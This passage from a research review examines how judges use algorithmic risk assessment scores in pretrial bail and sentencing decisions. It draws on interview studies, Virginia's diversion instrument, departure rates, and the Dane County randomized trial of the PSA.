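*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first appearance in Dane County, Wisconsin, which is a live hearing. The judge also has a sworn police statement. The defense lawyer sometimes adds how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether the defendant has work and family there. This information usually comes from an earlier interview by a paralegal. The prosecutor sometimes adds details about the arrest or the criminal record. State law directs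 the judge to consider ties to the community, which the PSA omits. Besides choosing between a signature bond and cash bail, the judge can order the defendant to be monitored, take drug tests or stay away from someone, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). After the randomized trial ended, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

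Of the three procedures, only Dane County's gives the defense a real chance to supply facts before the judge decides. In the other two places, most of the additional information comes from police or pretrial officers, so a judge who wants to correct the instrument has more material to support a harsher decision than a more lenient one. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city still rejected over half of the recommendations to detain, probably for other reasons, such as a different view of how much risk justifies jail.

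Hearings were also short in the four large urban courts that Esthappan (2024) studied in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. Staff said a pretrial hearing lasted between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, and most often five minutes. One judge received each report only when the case was called. In three of the four counties, judges said a shortage of public defenders often left defendants without a lawyer.

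Even in a short hearing, a judge may be weighing the case rather than simply adopting the recommendation. A PSA printout and a two-paragraph police statement take only a minute or two to read, and an experienced judge has seen thousands of them. But a five-minute hearing must also include the lawyers' arguments and the ruling, which leaves little time to ask why a defendant missed court last year or to check the record for mistakes.

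### How researchers have studied judges

Four studies provide most of the evidence here on what judges do with a score.

| Study | Judges | Method | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esthappan | 27 judges in four large urban courts, or 44 percent of those assigned to pretrial hearings | Interviews averaging 52 minutes in 2022 and 2023, plus 50 hours of observation in one court | Pretrial release |
| Yacoby and colleagues | 8 judges in two states that use the PSA | Judges thought aloud for about an hour while deciding hypothetical cases | Pretrial release |
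| *Ghosting the Machine* | 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties, or 17 percent of those approached | Interviews with a median length of 50 minutes, plus visits to two courthouses | Sentencing |
| *Judging Risk* | 85 of Virginia's 161 circuit judges | Anonymous survey by mail, from November 2017 to January 2018 | Sentencing |

Judges in these studies use scores to inform their decisions, confirm views they already hold, justify decisions in public and protect themselves from blame. Some ignore the scores altogether. The same judge may do several of these things in one day.

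### The score as information

When the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study read a PSA report, they first checked the violence flag and whether the charge was a felony. They then scanned the defendant's risk factors for anything unusual and turned to the recommendation. Several cared more about the risk factors than the scores. One judge considered the risk factors the most important part of the report, especially open cases and missed court dates.

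The PSA report is therefore useful to these judges partly as a summary of the criminal record. Without it, a Utah judge has to search for that record and decide when to stop looking. The printout may change a decision because it shows a missed court date that the judge would otherwise have overlooked, rather than because of the score. The judge is then still relying on their own judgment, with better information. A trial that gives judges the whole printout cannot separate the effect of the record from the effect of the score and recommendation.

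A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown treats a high score as a reason to investigate. He looks for what produced it and then decides whether he agrees. But he also said that scores are most useful when he has rushed into court unprepared, and the way he uses them then is close to ratification. He has no time to read the whole file, so he goes straight to the number and uses it to guess what the prosecutor will ask for.

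Scores at the ends of the scale seem to get the least scrutiny. One of the judges who thought aloud was comfortable accepting a 1 or a 6, and went back to the individual risk factors only for scores of 3, 4 or 5. In Esthappan's study, Judge Williams also found very high and very low scores the most useful. This saves time, and it may be reasonable if the extreme scores are the most reliable. But a mistaken 6 can harm a defendant more than a mistaken 4, and a judge who doesn't go back to the risk factors is less likely to notice it.

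Yacoby and colleagues also tested whether judges would use information about how easily a recommendation could change. They added a box to the report listing single changes to the defendant's record that would make the recommendation stricter or more lenient. For Alan Reed in New Orleans, the changes that would make it more lenient would include removing his old jail sentence.

All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the box, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training. Those judges could then explain the box correctly, but they ignored it too. Only one judge said a large jump in the recommendation would raise doubts about the PSA's arithmetic. The researchers suspect legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask what would have happened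 if the defendant had acted differently, but not how a formula would treat a different defendant.

The result matters for ratification because a judge can think hard about the defendant and still accept the instrument's recommendation without questioning its reliability. The box showed these judges which recommendations depended on a single fact, but they did not use this information to decide how much weight to give a recommendation.

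### Confirming a view or settling a close case

Some judges say they form a view first and then compare it with the recommendation. One judge who uses the PSA told Yacoby and colleagues about following the matrix for consistency when the two are close. Judge Miller, whom Esthappan interviewed, advised heeding the score for defendants whom a judge was going to release on recognizance anyway. Miller compared using the score this way to driving a Tesla on autopilot with both hands on the wheel.

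If these judges form their view first, their own judgment decides the clear cases, and the recommendation matters mainly in close ones. PBS Wisconsin reported on one such case from Dane County in 2018. Court commissioner Brian Asmus had to decide whether to set cash bail for a man who faced several misdemeanor charges and had missed court once before. The PSA recommended a signature bond with no conditions. Asmus called the case a "close call" and followed the recommendation. The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but he broke his promise that October.

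A judge who uses a recommendation to break a tie is not ratifying it if they have weighed the case and could have decided the other way. The recommendation can still affect many defendants if a court has many close cases. Tie-breaking also depends on the judge having a view before seeing the recommendation, which is hard to verify. The judges who thought aloud saw the recommendation together with the facts from the start, so their answers do not show what they would have decided without it.

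Agreement can also make a judge more confident without adding evidence. After learning that the changes in the box were hypothetical, one of the eight judges kept the original decision and felt even surer of it, although the box had contained no new facts about the defendant.

In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79 percent said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. If both figures cover the same judges, at least 16 percent frequently follow the recommendations without frequently agreeing with the scores. A judge may think that a score overstates the risk and still find the recommended conditions sensible, so this is not necessarily ratification.

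### Justifying the decision in public

In the Midwestern court that Esthappan observed, judges opened most hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges habitually said they were deciding "despite" the score and added a few perfunctory remarks about the case. Judge Hall said he sometimes cites the score to justify a decision that a victim opposes. If a victim wants the defendant in jail, for example, Hall can explain that the law and the score guide the bond he sets.

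When a judge has already decided using their own judgment, citing the score affects only the explanation, but anyone reading the transcript would think the score determined the decision. An appeal court looking for signs of excessive reliance could therefore find them in a case where the judge barely considered the score.

Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively, to legitimize punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence of selectivity than of a punitive pattern. Judge Hall's example is about resisting a demand for jail. Judge Garcia described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack, because it reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her go through six cases in half an hour with a standard script, then interrupt the next one to detain a defendant with a low score because the case involved a gun with a high-capacity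 magazine. Both times she followed her own view of the offense and the defendant over the score. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure how these practices affect who gets released.

### Protection from blame

Judges fear releasing someone who then hurts another person. Judge Jones called this a judge's worst nightmare, and judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that might put them in the paper the next day. In two of Esthappan's four counties, judges also had to win reelection. Judges had much less to fear from jailing someone needlessly, because that error stays hidden and rarely makes the news.

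If something goes wrong after a judge releases a defendant, the judge can cite a low risk score to defend the decision, but critics can use a high score as evidence of recklessness. According to Esthappan, judges face no political consequences for being harsher than the score indicates.

When a judge believes that a defendant can safely go home, a low score makes release easier because she has less to fear from public criticism. If the score is high, she may set bail that she considers unnecessary, so that she won't have to defend a release later. Both choices are deliberate, but in the second her concern for her own position has displaced her judgment of the defendant's risk. The score could therefore change her decision even if she learned nothing from it. The interviews are better evidence of the fear of blame than of its effect on particular defendants.

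### Believing that the court expects agreement

One judge told Yacoby and colleagues that judges had been asked to follow the PSA because researchers wanted to assess how well it worked. The judge often followed it even when the recommended conditions seemed a lot to ask of the defendant. But one of the researchers, who had attended the training, reported that trainers had told judges the final decision was still theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the PSA if judges never followed it.

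This is the clearest account of ratification in the four studies, because the judge had a different view and set it aside. It shows that a judge with full legal authority to depart can leave a training session believing they lack that authority. It comes from only one of eight judges, so it is not evidence of how common ratification is.

### Disregard

Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* found that only two of its 15 Pennsylvania judges regularly consulted the state's sentencing instrument. Neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a presentence report, the decision it was meant to inform.

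Their reasons had much to do with how the state presented the instrument. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the risk scores. For low- and high-risk defendants, the sentencing form showed only "Additional Information", which was advice to consider a presentence report. For everyone else it showed "NA". Judges already had settled habits about ordering these reports, and some did so in every trial case while others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they contained little a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail.

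Many judges knew little about the instrument. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used a risk instrument and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another answered her questions while attending an online training session for judges.

The study is weak evidence that judges resist risk scores in general, because the form did not show these judges any scores. A slim majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a case, and some preferred a more detailed instrument that their own county's presentence reports included. Other judges objected in principle. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Pruss discloses that she regularly contributes to campaigns against such technology, but the commission's own data support her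 main finding, since judges did not change how often they ordered presentence reports after the instrument arrived.

Virginia's judges receive a worksheet with a score and a recommendation. In Garrett and Monahan's survey in *Judging Risk*, about half said they always or almost always considered the results when sentencing drug and property offenders, and about a third said they usually did. Roughly half said they relied equally on the instrument and their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience. One judge reported paying the worksheets very little attention and compared using them to going to a psychic.

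Virginia judges sometimes appear to disregard risk scores because they lack adequate alternatives to prison. Seven in ten judges rated local alternatives, such as outpatient drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that more programs would change their sentences. A judge may believe the score and agree with the recommendation to divert an offender but have nowhere to send the person. Court data would still show a departure from the recommendation.

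### Whether judges' accounts match their behavior

Yacoby and colleagues warn that people often misdescribe their own reasoning, and that people in experiments have underestimated how much algorithmic advice affects them. Judges also have a motive to play down its influence, because discretion is central to their professional status. Two of the eight judges said they focused mainly on the details of the case, but then described deferring to the recommendation in certain situations.

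Judges' accounts of how they compare with their colleagues may also be unreliable. Nine of the judges Pruss interviewed remarked that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine saw themselves that way. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. In a survey of 137 judges in 37 states, which Garrett and Monahan summarize, many respondents believed their judgment was more accurate than a sentencing instrument.

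Some judges' accounts match the records. Angelova and colleagues asked judges in the mid-Atlantic city to rank the factors that mattered in setting money bail, and the answers were broadly consistent with court data. The commission's figures in Pennsylvania also support what judges there said about ignoring the instrument. Judges' claims that they read a score but decide independently of it are harder to confirm. One check is the Dane County trial, in which Danser, Greiner and colleagues found that the PSA moved commissioners' decisions modestly toward its recommendations (*Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*).

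Written reasons could provide another check, but judges are reluctant to give them. Garrett and Monahan asked judges about a possible Virginia sentencing rule that would require a written reason whenever a judge declined to divert a low-risk offender. Six in ten thought the rule would increase diversion, yet two-thirds opposed it. Several complained about the time, and one estimated that each explanation would take 3 to 10 minutes. Under a similar rule in a pretrial court that gives each defendant five minutes, the explanation could take longer than the hearing.

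## How often judges depart from the recommendation

Two research teams have used court records, rather than interviews with judges, to count departures in both directions. Angelova and colleagues studied bail in the large mid-Atlantic city. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia. There, a low risk score leads to a recommendation for diversion, meaning probation or another lighter punishment instead of the jail or prison term that the state's sentencing guidelines suggest. Most of the Virginia figures below come from their more detailed 2019 working paper of the same title.

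| Place and decision | Years | Cases | What counts as a departure | Overall rate | Harsher than recommended | More lenient than recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | October 2016 to March 2020 | 37,855 | The defendant stays in jail despite a recommendation to release, or gets out despite a recommendation to detain | 18% | 12% of release recommendations | 54% of detention recommendations |
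| Virginia, sentencing for drug, larceny and fraud felonies | July 2002 to June 2004 | About 9,400 | The judge refuses a recommended diversion, or diverts someone without a recommendation | No single figure | 56% of diversion recommendations | 16% of defendants without one |
| Virginia, same instrument | Later years, up to 2017 | Not given | The judge refuses a recommended diversion | No single figure | 60 to 65% of diversion recommendations | Not given |
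| Virginia, sentencing guidelines for all felonies | From July 1999 | Not given | The sentence falls outside the guideline range | About 20% | About 10% of all sentences | About 10% of all sentences |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe high rates of departure in the wider literature, though figures for each direction are harder to find.

In the Virginia rows, the same judges stay within the sentencing guidelines about 80 percent of the time but refuse most diversion recommendations, which appear on the same cover sheet just below the guideline range. One likely reason is that a judge who goes outside the range must explain why in writing, while a judge who refuses a diversion and imposes the guideline sentence doesn't have to, because that sentence still counts as compliant. Since 2009 legislators have also formally considered guideline compliance when deciding whether to reappoint judges.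 The comparison is rough, since a range is easier to follow than a yes-or-no recommendation. Still, departure rates probably depend on how much trouble a departure causes the judge, as well as on what the judge thinks of the advice.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Angelova and colleagues classify every bail decision as either release or detention, based on whether the defendant got out. Suppose the algorithm recommends release and the judge sets cash bail. The case counts as agreement if the defendant pays and as a departure if the defendant can't, although the judge made the same decision both times.

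The definition of a departure matters a great deal in the mid-Atlantic city, because the algorithm never recommended cash bail. It recommended release without conditions in about 25 percent of cases, release with check-ins by phone or in person in 59 percent, and detention in 16 percent. Yet judges had set money conditions for 37 percent of the defendants who got out. If every order of cash bail counted as a departure, the court's rate would be roughly 40 percent or higher instead of 18 percent. Angelova and colleagues use the simpler definition because the law there lets judges detain people outright and earlier studies of bail used the same two categories.

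The design of the decision matrix matters too. Utah's has five levels of release conditions, so a judge who puts the hypothetical Alan Reed on level 3 instead of level 4 has departed by one count and agreed by another. The overall rate also depends on how often a matrix recommends each action. Imagine that the mid-Atlantic judges kept rejecting 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations, but that a stricter matrix recommended detention in 40 percent of cases. Their overall rate would rise to about 29 percent without any judge having become more independent. (In reality the two rates would shift as well, because the stricter matrix would recommend detaining people with lower scores.)

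Staff can also change a recommendation before the judge sees it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, which has a separate instrument for bail. A Virginia pretrial officer who disagrees with that instrument's recommendation can override it but must give the court a written reason. Many officers and other staff described less formal ways to change the result, some of which leave no record. For example, one question asks whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week. An officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the job was on the books, because he thought the question was meant to find out whether the person's time had some structure. If his answer changes the recommendation from detention to release and the judge agrees, the data count the judge as following the instrument, even though the recommendation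 depended partly on the officer's judgment.

A pretrial manager in a rural county told Riley that counties in her state calculate the PSA differently, partly because the state agency had told them to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them. A judge in one county might therefore agree with a recommendation that a neighboring county would not have produced for the same defendant.

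### Virginia's diversion recommendation

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. It needed prison beds, so it also aimed to divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and had a new sentencing commission identify those who posed the least risk. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines for this purpose.

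The commission built its instrument from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and used it to predict a new felony conviction within three years. The score adds up points for the type of offense, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the commission launched a revised version statewide in July 2002, with a cutoff meant to select the 25 percent of defendants with the lowest risk. To be eligible, a defendant must be convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony, have no violent conviction, and have a guidelines recommendation of jail or prison. For someone facing prison, diversion can mean a shorter term in jail.

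A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheet. If the score is below the cutoff, a tick appears on the cover sheet next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge has to turn to a later page to see the score, which shows only how the defendant compares with others, not the probability of reoffending.

In the early years, Virginia judges diverted 44 percent of the people recommended for diversion and 16 percent of those who were not. Prosecutors may have made some of the decisions not to follow a recommendation, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions in the state come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and defense have already agreed on. Both sides can see the risk assessment while they negotiate, though the judge has to approve the deal. About 30 percent of the defendants who seemed eligible had no risk assessment, and commission staff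 said this was more likely when a plea deal fixed the sentence.

Judges rejected the recommendation more often than they followed it, but it still affected sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with defendants just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

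### What happened to incarceration and reoffending

To estimate the effect on Virginia's courts as a whole, Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed after July 2002 for eligible defendants and for ineligible ones, whose sentences the instrument should not have affected. Eligible defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point (margin of error about ±1.7), their sentences grew by about 4 percent (±4.4), and the share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points (±1), according to the estimates for the published version (Stevenson and Doleac, *Online Appendix*, 2023). All three estimates are consistent with no change, so the study did not detect the drop in imprisonment that the reform was meant to produce.

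Sentences fell by roughly 7 percent for the fifth of eligible defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The state had told judges to consider leniency for people below the cutoff but had said nothing about being tougher on everyone else. Judges probably took a sheet without a tick to mean that the defendant had failed to qualify as low risk, and sentenced more harshly as a result. This added severity seems to have canceled out the added leniency.

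Moving jail time from safer people to riskier ones should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no good evidence that it did. They considered whether jail made people more likely to reoffend, which would have hidden a benefit. But defendants just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. A more likely explanation is that the risk scores predicted reoffending poorly. Virginia's instrument had an AUC of 0.58, not far above a coin toss. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more facts, including race, reached only 0.59. They suspect that both figures are low partly because the eligible defendants are all fairly similar low-level offenders, which leaves few easy comparisons.

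### Which defendants got more or less than their score suggested

The other explanation for why crime did not fall is the judges' choice of which defendants to spare. The appendix compares the sentences of defendants who had the same judge, risk score and guideline sentence, and the same predicted risk under the machine-learning model.

| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
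|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Age is the most important factor, and the one on which judges depart most from the instrument. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison add only 9. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older defendants, with or without a recommendation.

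Differences in criminal record explain little of this gap. A 21-year-old with the same score as a 40-year-old probably has a lighter record, because many of his points come from being young. But the guideline sentence reflects the record, and taking it into account barely reduces the estimate, from 25 percent shorter to 24. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges were pursuing a goal other than prediction. Courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy, and a judge can hold that view while knowing that young people reoffend more.

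The result for unemployment is similar. The instrument counts joblessness against a defendant, while judges seem to have felt some sympathy for people who sell drugs or steal because they are poor. Judges do not seem to have simply approved the recommendation in either case. They do not seem to have been correcting the instrument's forecasts either, because in the working paper a defendant's risk according to an alternative model did not predict whether the judge would depart. That test used only facts in the records, though, so it could not account for what a judge noticed in the courtroom.

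### How the influence of the recommendation faded

The gap in sentences at the cutoff was widest in the first two years. It had already shrunk when Stevenson and Doleac moved their two-year window forward by one year, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. Judges also diverted a smaller share of low-risk defendants over time, 45–50 percent in the early years and 35–40 percent in the later ones.

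Judges may have found that the instrument added little to what they already knew, or they may have paid attention at first because it was new and their training was recent. The shortage of treatment programs that Virginia judges complained about would explain the decline only if it had worsened. Whatever the cause, an evaluation of the first two years would have overstated how much the instrument mattered later. Riley notes the same problem in pretrial research, where reductions in detention have sometimes faded within months.

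According to *Judging Risk*, by 2016, 46 percent of the offenders who qualified for the assessment scored as low risk, so judges had to decide whether to follow the recommendation in nearly half of eligible cases.

### Harsher or more lenient

The mid-Atlantic percentages make judges look more lenient than the number of people affected does. Judges rejected 12 percent of release recommendations, which kept roughly 3,800 defendants in jail, and 54 percent of detention recommendations, which let about 3,300 out. More defendants were in the first group because release recommendations were about five times as common as detention recommendations.

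If judges had followed the algorithm in every case, about 84 percent of defendants would have been released before trial, compared with the 83 percent who actually were. The judges' departures changed who was jailed but hardly changed how many people were.

Among defendants recommended for detention, those who were released had fewer previous arrests and convictions than those who stayed in jail, and more of them faced drug or traffic charges. They were also less likely to be homeless or to lack a telephone. Among defendants recommended for release, those who stayed in jail had longer records, and more of them were homeless, had no telephone or lived out of state. These differences may partly reflect judges' opinions about who will return to court, and partly who could afford bail. If a judge sets a $500 deposit for two defendants recommended for release, and only the one with a salary can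 pay it, the homeless one stays in jail and is counted as a harsh departure from the recommendation.

A matrix also limits which departures are possible. Utah's never recommends jail, so a judge there can depart from it by jailing someone, but not by releasing someone it recommended jailing. In such a court, departures can undermine a reform meant to reduce detention, but can do little to help it beyond lightening release conditions.

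Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had accepted every diversion recommendation and sentenced everyone else as they actually did. The share of eligible defendants behind bars, which barely changed in reality, would have fallen by 19 percentage points if nobody below the cutoff had gone to jail or prison. It would have fallen by 7 points if those who had been facing prison had been given a year in jail instead.

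Compliance with the recommendations would have harmed young defendants most. Their chance of incarceration relative to older defendants would have risen by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on how strictly the simulation defined compliance. It actually rose by about 4. By departing from the recommendations, judges undid much of the diversion policy, but they also protected young defendants from a formula that counts youth as a risk factor. Whether that was a good result depends on what one thinks sentencing is for. Judges' discretion can also make sentencing more lenient. When a simulation combined the milder rule with a ban on sparing people above the cutoff, the share incarcerated rose by about 5 points because everyone above the cutoff served some time, although the average sentence was still shorter.

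Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenses could only authorize harsher punishment, by raising the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent for people with higher scores. In their working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the first cutoff did get sentences about 34 percent longer. But after the instrument was introduced, the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores gave judges political cover for leniency, an idea several judges suggested to them. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after the prisoner whose crimes featured in attack ads in the 1980s. The sample is small and nobody has tested the explanation directly, but it fits the fear of blame that judges described to Esthappan.

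### Departures by race

At the same risk score, Black defendants in Virginia received sentences about 27 percent longer than other defendants did. The gap was 15 percent among defendants who also had the same guideline sentence, and 12 or 13 percent among those who had the same judge as well. More serious cases and tougher courts therefore explain about half of the original gap, but not the rest.

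Two studies found that departures favored white defendants, but they disagree about which kind of departure was responsible. In the working paper, Black defendants above the cutoff were about 3 percentage points less likely than comparable white defendants to get diversion without a recommendation. Among defendants with a recommendation, the paper found no significant racial difference in who got diversion. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by a scholar named Ho that found nearly the reverse. Going by risk scores alone, judges sentenced Black and white defendants about equally harshly, but when the instrument recommended probation for a low-risk offender, they rejected the recommendation more often if the offender was Black. Black offenders got probation 6 percent less often than similar white offenders and served about a month longer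 on average.

Pretrial evidence is similar but less precise. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges detained despite a release recommendation were more likely to be nonwhite than those they released. They also had longer criminal records, and the comparison does not separate the effect of race from that of criminal record. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others.

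Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that introducing a risk score in Virginia made sentencing more racially unequal statewide. The difference in incarceration between Black and white defendants did not detectably change, although in the working paper they could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. Judges had been sentencing Black defendants more severely before 2002, so unequal departures may have continued an old disparity without adding to it. But among the half of judges whose sentences responded most to the cutoff, sentences for Black defendants grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' sentences. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalize, since judges who respond strongly to a risk score may be unusual in other ways.

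Forbidding departures would not reliably remove the inequality either, because the recommendations themselves are unequal. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence to score as low risk, mainly because of differences in previous incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. In the simulations where judges always followed the recommendation, the racial gap in incarceration changed by anywhere from a 2-point decrease to a 3-point increase.

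### What agreement leaves unexplained

An 18 percent departure rate shows that judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not simply copy the algorithm, but it shows much less about how they handled the other 82 percent of cases. Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases and depart in 18. One reads every file before looking at the recommendation. The other opens the file only in the 30 cases where a pretrial officer has flagged a problem or the charge sounds alarming, and signs the remaining 70 recommendations unread. In those 70 cases, nobody with the power to decide otherwise considers doing so. Yet the two judges have identical overall departure rates, and their rates of harsher and more lenient departures could easily match too.

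A high departure rate can be as hard to interpret as a low one. Virginia's judges refused most of the recommended diversions, but the recommendation still affected their sentences. Comparing judges' decisions with ones made without the recommendation gives better evidence of why they agree with it.

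## How far the recommendation moves the decision

In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when they saw it and 69.9 percent when they did not. The effect of the recommendation is only the difference, 5.6 percentage points, because the rest of the agreement would have happened anyway.

The trials in Dane County and Utah used random assignment to create comparable groups of cases with and without the recommendation. Researchers relied on a change in the law in Kentucky and on a cutoff in the scores in the mid-Atlantic city.

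### The arithmetic in Dane County

Court staff in Dane County calculated the PSA for every case that reached a first appearance hearing between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. They gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai and colleagues explain that a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and that nobody else knew which were pending, so prosecutors could not influence whether a case got a printout.

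Staff calculated the PSA in both groups, so researchers can compare commissioners' decisions with the recommendations even in cases where the commissioners never saw them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the counts for 1,891 cases, one per defendant.

| Recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
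| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Without the PSA, the commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9 percent). With it, they agreed in 716 of 948 (75.5 percent). The difference is 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. If it is 5.6 points, about one in thirteen of the agreements in the PSA group happened because of the PSA.

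Even the 69.9 percent agreement partly reflects how common signature bonds are. The commissioners ordered them in three-quarters of cases, and the PSA recommended them in almost two-thirds. Someone who ordered signature bonds at random, as often as the commissioners did, would have matched the recommendation about 57 percent of the time.

The effect looks larger as a share of the disagreements. Commissioners disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the PSA printout and 24.5 percent with it, so the printout reduced disagreements by about 19 percent. The 5.6-point drop is a net figure. If the printout also pushed some commissioners away from the recommendation, perhaps because a high score made them look harder at the file, it changed more than 5.6 percent of decisions.

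The same 19 percent gives a rough idea of how much ratification could explain the result. If a commissioner approved a random share of the recommendations unread and decided all the other cases as if the PSA did not exist, agreement in the unread cases would rise from about 70 to 100 percent. The commissioner would have to approve the recommendation unread in 19 percent of all cases to raise average agreement by 5.6 points. The true share could be lower if some commissioners learned something from the printout, or much higher if they approved recommendations unread mainly in easy cases.

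The trial cannot show which individual decisions changed. Commissioner Brian Asmus's "close call", which he settled by following the PSA, may well be one of them. According to the Associated Press (2019), the complaint in one of the defendant's cases alleged that he threw his fiancée to the floor, punched her and took her phone when she called 911. The lawyers had argued over cash bail. Without the printout, Asmus might have set it, or he might still have ordered the signature bond.

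The lawyers in Dane County also saw the printout, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. A prosecutor might ask for less bail when the recommendation is a signature bond, and the commissioner might grant the request. The 5.6 points include any such effect of the recommendation through the lawyers.

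### Shifts in both directions

In Dane County, when the commissioners disagreed with the PSA, they were usually more lenient than it recommended. Seeing the PSA printout moved their decisions toward its recommendation. When it recommended cash bail, the share of defendants who got cash bail rose from 43 to 52 percent. When it recommended a signature bond, that share fell from 15 to 11 percent.

These shifts almost canceled out. Both groups ended up with 705 signature bonds, so anyone looking only at how often commissioners set cash bail would conclude that the PSA had no effect. That is largely why Imai and colleagues reported little overall effect from the same trial. Their average measures whether decisions became harsher or more lenient, while the agreement rate measures whether decisions moved toward the recommendation.

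The shift toward the recommendation was largest among higher-risk defendants. At the study site, a score of 5 for new criminal activity led to a recommendation of cash bail. Griffin and colleagues report that 58 percent of defendants with that score received a signature bond when the commissioner had no PSA, and 45 percent when the commissioner had one. Bail of $500 or less replaced most of the lost signature bonds, and bail above $500 became only slightly more common.

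### Misconduct, sex and race

The changes in bail had no measurable effect on defendants' later behavior. In the final report, 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest or citation before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial, or racial fairness.

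The researchers offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The PSA may have sorted Dane County defendants poorly by risk, since people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have done little to change behavior. The researchers estimate that about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail, while the rest would behave the same either way.

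If that estimate is right, a trial of this size had almost no chance of detecting a change in misconduct. In the first-year data, the printout moved about 3.6 percent of cases from a signature bond to cash bail and about 2.1 percent the other way. If cash bail would prevent misconduct by 5 percent of the defendants in each group, the stricter decisions would have prevented it in about 2 cases per 1,000, and the more lenient ones would have allowed it in about 1. Commissioners could have followed the recommendation much more often with almost the same result, so the absence of a difference in misconduct does not show that they ignored it.

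The first-year data suggest that the PSA affected decisions about women and men differently. Imai and colleagues report that 79 percent of women received a signature bond without the PSA and 84 percent with it. For men, the share was 74 percent without it and 72 percent with it. The PSA does not use sex as an input, but it seems to have widened an existing gap. A more detailed analysis suggested that commissioners became more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with riskier men. That finding is tentative because the analysis covers only 400 women and assumes that the researchers knew everything relevant that the commissioners knew, which is doubtful when lawyers can add facts at the hearing.

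Among men, signature bonds fell from 76 to 73 percent for white defendants and from 71 to 70 percent for nonwhite defendants. Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences. But each of the four groups had fewer than 400 men, so the margin of error for a change in the racial gap is about 9 percentage points either way. A fairly large change could have gone undetected in the first-year data.

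### The same shift in Utah, with much less agreement

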